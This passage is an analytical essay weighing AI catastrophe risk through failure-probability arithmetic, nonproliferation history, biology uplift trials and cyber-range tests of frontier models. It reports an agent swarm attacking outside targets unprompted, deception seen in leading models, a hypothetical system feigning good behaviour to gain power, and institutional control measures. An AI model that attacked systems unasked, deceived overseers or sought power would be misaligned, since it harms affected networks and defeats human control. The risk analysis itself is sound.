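These numbers are also only illustrative. Even 0.2% is more than 600 times the risk Compton was willing to accept for a single test.

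The yearly risk also depends on the number of developers. Five more, each as careful as the existing ones, would raise it to about 18%. New competitors might also make everyone less careful. Adding a sixth developer would raise the risk from 9.6% to 11.4% if p stayed at 2%, but to nearly 17% if the extra competition raised every developer's p to 3%. With only one developer, the risk would fall to 2%, as long as that developer didn't become careless without rivals or outside critics to watch it.

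Failures at different developers are probably not independent, because developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. In the extreme case, where a shared flaw made either all five fail or none, the yearly risk would be 2%. A safety technique that worked for one company would probably also help the others, which is a good reason to publish it.

The formula doesn't show that developers are more dangerous than terrorists. A thousand people who each have a 0.1% chance of a successful attack produce a yearly risk of 63%. Adding the five developers raises it to 67%. Stopping all the terrorists would reduce the total to 9.6%, whereas making the developers ten times safer would reduce it only to about 64%. That comparison weights every catastrophe equally, but most terrorist attacks would do far less damage than the extinction that Barnett and Scher fear. Deciding which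 threat deserves more attention requires knowing how likely and how severe each one is.

Amodei objects to thinking of p as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that some people imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks that developers and governments can make the risk very small through their choices. This is a fair warning against treating 2% as a fact about the technology, although Barnett and Scher would answer that nobody yet knows which choices would be enough.

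### Is the risk too speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss. In this scenario, an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against the intent of its developer or user. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet and that no amount of observation can settle now.

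This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't make the risk small in the meantime. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero for all five developers or 4% for each of them. The average is still 2%, and the chance of a failure in the first year is 9.2%, hardly less than before. AI also differs from asteroids in an important way, because developers learn about more capable AI partly by building it, whereas looking at an asteroid doesn't bring it any closer.

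Another version of the objection is that dangerous AI may be possible but is a long way off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take on more AI research gradually, without a sudden moment when it begins to improve itself. They think the dangers come mainly from its use in the wider world, where organisations adopt new systems slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the important early users are the AI companies themselves. They know the technology well, face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own work, so the caution of hospitals and courts won't slow them down. The project expects AI to enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. It agrees the change will be gradual, but argues that gradual growth can still be extremely fast.

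The dates are only forecasts, but the point about AI companies is strong. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to do harm. A developer can also run an experimental model on its own servers without waiting for them.

Amodei's position has moved over the past year. In January, Amodei (2026) complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some prominent voices in 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By September he wanted to slow the whole industry down. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the models' safety would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. But he thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and that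 spending another year or two on this could greatly reduce the danger.

### Can ordinary institutions keep control?

Narayanan and Kapoor's more practical objection is that people can control AI without giving it perfect aims. They accept that AI will become ever more capable, but think people can stop it from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and limit its access to what the task requires. It can also have the system shut down automatically when it crosses a set threshold, and arrange the work so that people can reverse the system's actions. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can help supervise more capable ones.

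They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

They also don't think competition always rewards recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But in other industries, such as mining and aviation, companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost.

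Much of this is convincing for AI that a hospital or airline buys. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well in order to gain more power, because its good performance on small tasks would be poor evidence of how it would behave on large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem, and point out that AI can also help to detect deception and that developers can look inside a model, which employers cannot do with employees.

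That may be enough if detection improves faster than deception. But the self-driving car companies could make mistakes that the rest of the world survived, and regulators could see which company was at fault. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very powerful company might do such widespread damage that its later bankruptcy would be little consolation. They think the remedy is to prevent any company from becoming that powerful.

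Their approach also focuses on how organisations use AI, but a model can cause trouble while its developer is still testing it. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That is a personal prediction, but an airline's careful purchasing rules would not prevent such a takeover.

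### Which danger should shape the rules?

Most of these authors accept that both misuse and loss of control are possible. Barnett and Scher include biological weapons among the catastrophes they want to prevent, and Amodei names loss of control and bioterrorism in the same sentence. They disagree about which danger should determine the rules.

Barnett and Scher argue from loss of control, and they call plans for an American race to superintelligence "reckless and dangerous". Hendrycks and colleagues, who design their nonproliferation measures around terrorists, conclude that "access to AI systems that can engineer weapons of mass destruction must have restrictions". Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a strategy against either misuse or loss of control. They grant that it might help contain a superintelligence, but argue that it would also leave the market to fewer companies.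 They worry more about people and companies using AI for their own ends than about loss of control, and they doubt that a compromise between these views would work.

Amodei tries to combine the two concerns. In September he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." But in November he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. This reasoning makes sense if the country that builds powerful AI can control it. If nobody can, as Barnett and Scher believe, it matters much less who builds it first.

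The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His question matters most to people who think the danger begins with the leading developers, because those companies would be policing themselves.

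Heads of AI companies who agree on slowing down can still disagree about what should slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI supports Amodei's proposal and says his company will also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk also endorsed the proposal, but he expects research to continue at much the same speed and says companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a dangerous model would make it harder for a terrorist to use, but the company would still be running it in its own data centre, perhaps to help build the next one.

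## What the nuclear, chemical and biological record shows

Advocates of AI nonproliferation often cite nuclear weapons as proof that governments can keep a dangerous technology from spreading widely. Hendrycks and colleagues want to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and they say export controls have helped make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. Their three levers copy measures that governments already use against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those measures have worked better against some threats than others.

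### The nuclear bargain

The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two groups. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire the weapons. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members with the technology are supposed to help them.

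The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the countries without weapons are keeping their promise. Each must declare its nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration. Inspectors measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. The treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept these inspections.

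Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not sell nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the resulting material. After India used a reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. The Australia Group coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports.

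Hendrycks and colleagues write that the NPT united the major powers to keep bomb material away from terrorists. The treaty may have had that effect, since regularly counted material is harder to steal. But its text never mentions terrorists, and inspectors look for governments that divert their own material rather than guarding it against theft. The NPT is therefore a better precedent for dealing with small pariah states than with terrorist groups.

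### Forecasts and failures

Before he became president, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Only five countries had tested a bomb by then. In March 1963, Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

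Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

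Nine nuclear powers is far fewer than the 25 Kennedy warned of, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't account for all of the difference. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. Others probably decided that a bomb would cost too much or alarm their neighbours. The treaty made it easier for countries to abstain by giving them some assurance that their neighbours were too, but nobody can say how many more nuclear powers there would have been without it.

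North Korea shows how a member of the NPT can cheat and then leave. It joined in 1985, and inspections began in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors' analysis of its nuclear waste soon suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them into two sites that might have settled the matter. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its main nuclear facilities in exchange for two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced that it was leaving the treaty, the first member to do so according to the International Peace Institute (2010), and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads.

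The inspectors found the first discrepancies within months, but other governments couldn't agree on how to make North Korea comply. Still, the first nuclear test came fourteen years after those discrepancies and almost four years after the inspectors had left. An AI agreement might give much less warning, because a company with a working data centre could resume a forbidden training run the day it expelled the inspectors.

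The worst known failure of supplier controls grew out of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. In the 1970s the scientist A. Q. Khan set up a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. He later used the network to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Libya alone ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts. Khan also supplied a weapon design. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities removed thousands of centrifuge components from a ship bound for Tripoli, and Libya publicly gave up its programme two months later.

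In the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the analyst David Albright calls the Khan cases a massive failure of export controls, although people often call them a success for nonproliferation. His criticism has merit, since Khan had sold nuclear technology for well over a decade. Khan was also the kind of trusted insider whom AI companies would have to worry about.

But Libya was still a long way from a bomb. It had barely unpacked much of its equipment. RUSI reports that some accounts blame the difficulty of passing on expertise along with hardware, while others blame the weakness of the Libyan state. Iran did much better, receiving drawings and sample centrifuges in the late 1980s and developing at least ten centrifuge models since. A country that stole the weights of an AI model would have an easier time than either, because it could run the finished model without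 learning how to train one.

### Keeping weapons from terrorists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries that had little money to guard them. In 1991 the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling them. The resulting programme had deactivated 7,616 of about 13,300 warheads by May 2013, according to its final scorecard, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus become free of nuclear weapons.

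These figures are weak evidence about terrorism, since no terrorist was likely to steal an intercontinental missile. Better security at the places that stored warheads and nuclear material was more relevant. The United States paid for locks and guards in a country that had recently been its enemy, because a theft there could endanger Americans. The same reasoning would support helping a foreign AI company protect its model weights. However, recovering stolen weights, unlike recovering stolen uranium, may not solve the problem, because the company can't know how many copies remain.

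The law also had a gap around non-state actors, because the main weapons treaties are agreements between governments. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, traces the attempt to fill this gap to a 2003 speech by President George W. Bush. In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council (2004) ordered all states not to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against anyone who tried to make, acquire or use them. The resolution binds even countries that never joined the NPT, but a weak government may pass the required laws and have no means of enforcing them.

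No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon, but that was also true before 2004. The difficulty of making bomb material is probably a bigger reason for this than any law.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans these weapons for every member, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it, and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the size of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

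Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. A weapons laboratory is hard to tell from a vaccine laboratory by its equipment. Similarly, a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one training a harmless model. The failure to agree on inspections is a discouraging precedent for Hendrycks and colleagues, who model their proposed agreement not to publish dangerous weights on the convention. Publication is easy to see, though, so their agreement would need inspectors mostly to detect secret transfers.

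The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also applies its ban to every member, but it does have inspectors. Members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, including the very large ones in Russia and the United States. Cheating remained possible even so. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators held its government responsible for a 2017 attack with the nerve agent sarin.

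### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what a rich and determined terrorist group can do. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. By the mid-1990s it had around 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. Some members had graduate training in chemistry, biology and medicine. The group could buy laboratory equipment openly, and the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation.

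Aum tried biological weapons first, making repeated attempts over several years to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. Its anthrax bacteria belonged to a harmless strain, and its other material and dispersal methods seem to have been poor. The group then turned to sarin and built an expensive factory to make it in huge quantities, but the factory never worked properly. Sarin from a smaller supply killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly made an impure batch and released it by crude means on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people by the usual count and injuring thousands.

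One reading is that a lack of practical skill holds terrorists back. Aum had money, scientists, privacy, years to experiment and access to published research, but it couldn't get its biological weapons to work. Many laboratory skills are tacit, meaning people learn them by practice and find them hard to write down. If this was Aum's main difficulty, an AI model that gives better written answers would have helped only a little. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make a similar point about biological attacks, which also require materials and specialised equipment. They prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

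The same history supports a more worrying reading. Some of Aum's failures came from bad choices that an experienced specialist might have noticed. But the group couldn't consult an outsider without risking exposure, and its own scientists may have been afraid to tell Asahara that a project was failing. An AI model could advise such a group privately at every stage without reporting it to the police. Aum's chemists also did better than its biologists, so lack of skill was a bigger obstacle to some kinds of weapon than to others.

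I find neither reading conclusive, and a single group with an erratic leader is weak evidence for both. But the two readings lead to different predictions. If tacit skill is the obstacle, beginners in a real laboratory should do about as well with an AI model as without one, whereas the model should help them a lot if they mainly need someone to catch their mistakes.

### Uranium, chips and weights

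The nuclear comparison can refer to AI chips or to model weights, and it works much better for chips.

| Property | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common, but enrichment is difficult | Few companies can make them | Expensive to create, then almost free to reproduce |
| Detectability | Inspectors can measure it and find traces of it | Large data centres are visible, but a few chips are easy to hide | A file has no physical signature |
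| Ease of copying | Each kilogram requires more enrichment | Each chip requires a highly specialised factory | Anyone with access can make a perfect copy |
| Amount needed over time | Roughly stable for a simple bomb | Falls for a fixed capability and rises at the frontier | One copy is enough, and smaller models can match older large ones |
| Civilian value | Limited, since most power reactors use a much less enriched form | Very high across the economy | Very high, and the same file may have harmful uses |

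Whether a restriction can last depends most on how the required amount of the restricted resource changes over time. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb requires less uranium every year. Governments could begin by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She thinks a ban on a fixed AI capability would likewise require watching more and more people. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments didn't need to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years.

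A bomb still needs about as much uranium as before, but enriching the uranium has become easier. Centrifuge plants are smaller and use far less electricity than earlier enrichment plants, and RUSI notes that more of the necessary information is public and more manufacturers can make the parts. Nuclear controls have survived this gradual change, but they might not have if the cost of a bomb had fallen as fast as the cost of a given AI capability.

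Civilian value also makes chips harder to control than bomb material. Few people outside the military or a research reactor have a good reason to own highly enriched uranium, so a secret purchase is suspicious in itself. Advanced chips have millions of legitimate users, so a rule strict enough to catch every small purchase by a terrorist would burden hospitals and universities.

Encryption software may be a better precedent for model weights than uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted its export because criminals could use it to hide their messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and changes in government policy eventually undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent isn't exact, because the underlying encryption methods were already public, whereas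 a company can keep its best weights secret. But it suggests that weights would be hard to control once released.

### Who keeps the weapon

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. This arrangement makes sense if the main danger comes from everyone else, as the misuse argument for AI assumes.

Nonproliferation makes much less sense if possession itself is the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each nuclear-armed country has an independent 0.1% chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year. By the formula used earlier, the yearly risk would be about 2.5% with 25 such countries and about 0.9% with nine. Preventing further spread keeps the risk from rising, but only disarmament or greater caution by the existing nine could reduce it. Likewise, preventing the spread of AI would not reduce the risk that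 existing developers lose control of their own systems.

The five recognised powers have not disarmed. SIPRI counts 12,187 warheads worldwide and expects the total to start rising after a long decline. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the NPT review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, for the third time in a row. The United States blamed Iran for violating the treaty, while Iran accused the nuclear powers of refusing to give up their arsenals. The treaty still has 191 members, so resentment of the bargain has not destroyed it. But an AI regime that asked most countries to accept permanent restrictions, while a few companies advanced freely, would probably cause similar resentment.

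The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for people worried about loss of control. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous enough to lead to a weapon. Countries could do safer work under licence. The American report Baruch drew on had argued that inspections alone wouldn't be enough, because national nuclear programmes would remain rivals and civilian work could take a country most of the way to a bomb. Once the authority was operating, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

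The chemical and biological weapons conventions also ban everyone from possessing the weapons they cover, but most governments were willing to do without those weapons. The Baruch Plan concerned a technology that governments badly wanted, for energy as well as war, and the international authority it proposed would have continued to develop that technology. The equivalent for AI would be to put the most dangerous research under common control instead of leaving it to trusted companies.

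The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up the veto. It thought Baruch's plan would leave the Americans with a monopoly until the authority was ready, and with the knowledge of how to build bombs afterwards. The Americans feared that if they disarmed first, the Soviets would never accept effective controls. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI version of the plan would require several companies in rival countries to give up their most advanced research at about the same time, whereas Baruch's plan would have required only one country to give up a working weapon.

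## Controlled tests of attackers aided by AI and of AI systems themselves

Aum Shinrikyo's history doesn't show whether expert advice could have made up for the group's lack of practical skill. Researchers can't test this on terrorists, but they can give ordinary people a laboratory task and measure how much AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

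### Beginners in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

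The five tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each one and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which ones came from participants with access to AI.

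Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered people.

The trial is also weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes in either group, it could easily have missed a real benefit. They calculated afterwards that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

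The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Since 1 would mean no effect, AI may have made no difference or even lowered the novice's chances. The upper end is more informative, because it suggests that AI in mid-2025 probably didn't triple a novice's chances.

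People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. More of the AI group also succeeded in keeping cells alive (69%, compared with 55%), and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance.

These results don't fit the usual account of tacit skill very well. More than half of the beginners without AI managed cell culture, which biologists had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells. It was also the task where AI seemed to help most. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA. The AI users needed correct sequences and reagents, but the models often suggested the wrong ones. This was a failure of knowledge and reasoning,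 not of manual skill, so a better model might fix it.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants had a working laboratory, all the materials and no police to hide from. They also practised the steps as separate tasks and didn't have to combine them into a complete project. It was harder in other ways, because they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help. Aum, by contrast, had years and several trained scientists. AI might help a trained person more than a beginner, because someone with training can recognise a bad answer and knows what to ask next.

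Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models, so the best evidence on hands-on uplift is about models more than a year old.

### Why written tests give a different picture

The same generation of models looked much more dangerous in a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, better than 94% of the experts. The beginners in the laboratory trial could use o3, and Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on this test.

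One explanation is that experts wrote the questions. A good question about a failed experiment already contains the details that matter, in the right technical terms. A beginner whose own experiment fails has to notice those details first. If they can only tell the model that the liquid looks cloudy, it has little information for diagnosing the failure. They may also be unable to tell when its answer is wrong. Finally, a laboratory procedure may require dozens of correct actions over several weeks, rather than one right answer.

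The participants may also have used the models badly. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although looking at cells is a large part of the work. But people who used AI more didn't do noticeably better with their cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it.

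Results from studies of computer-based work have changed more over time. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an early OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat. A RAND exercise likewise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without AI. But in a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet.

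That doesn't make them four times as likely to produce a pathogen, since somebody still has to do the physical work. But it does suggest that newer models have become much better at the kind of help that didn't work for the people assembling DNA. The review also reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on some laboratory-automation tasks. If machines or hired technicians do more of the physical work, a beginner's poor lab skills will be less of an obstacle.

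In 2025, o3 had already reached the expert-virologist threshold for Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed publication ban on the written test, but the laboratory trial showed that a beginner using o3 was still very likely to fail. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) thought that tacit knowledge and uncertain biological data made uplift hard to measure, so regulators can't expect a single score to settle the matter.

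### What experts expect

A laboratory trial can't estimate how often someone will cause an epidemic. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to guess the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

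If these yearly risks stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the institute's summary, some of the specified AI abilities already exist.

The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and similar measures would bring the risk back near its original level. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards.

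The 1.5% estimate depends partly on a written test, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to think it is too high. In a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

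Learning the results changed people's estimates only modestly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey counted accidents as well as attacks, and it included outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage even if fewer than 100,000 people died.

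The forecasters' initial disagreement is perhaps the most important result. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their estimates became closer after they saw the trial results and each other's forecasts. They may have learned from what they saw, or they may have moved towards the group, as people tend to do.

Parry and colleagues also asked what result in a future trial would change people's minds. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. But the forecasters predicted that only about 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial, and 11% in 2030. They had recently overestimated AI's usefulness and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have been rising faster than most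 forecasters expected.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack itself, so researchers can test it without recruiting beginners. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks.

One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company. The model starts with access to the network and must reach sensitive data in a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and lets a model process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes.

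Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, as AISI reported in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

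These samples are small. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement is therefore probably real, and it came without the release of a new model.

Neither range is much like a well-defended company's network. No security staff monitored the ranges, there was little defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

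AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, to address some of these problems. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Its security controls are much stronger, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one run cut short by an infrastructure fault. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, but the change since April is very large.

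The attacks were also cheap. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took almost 43 hours. Even a petty criminal could afford these attacks, but he would need a model of this quality without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off.

Zero Energy still had no people to notice and respond to an attack. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and AISI had turned off some of the usual Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the network may nonetheless have been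 more secure than those of many real companies, but it warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, hardly better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If evasion really has improved so little, alert security staff may still stop an attack that would succeed on an unmonitored network.

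Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with AISI's unless they mean different things by "hardened". The word matters because developers use it in their own rules. OpenAI puts a model in its highest cyber category, Critical, if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in this category in September and restricted access to its full cyber abilities. Zero Energy supports that decision, although results from a simulated office network may not carry over to critical systems such as power stations.

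None of these tests measures uplift in the sense used for the laboratory trial, because AISI did not compare human attackers working with and without AI. A skilled criminal might do better with the model than it does alone, or might gain little from it because he already has good tools. But if a model can complete the attack alone, the person directing it needs less skill, and the model could also complete the attack with nobody directing it.

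### Attacks that nobody requested

In all these tests, AISI told the models to attack. A test for loss of control has to measure what a model does when it has not been told to attack, or has been told not to.

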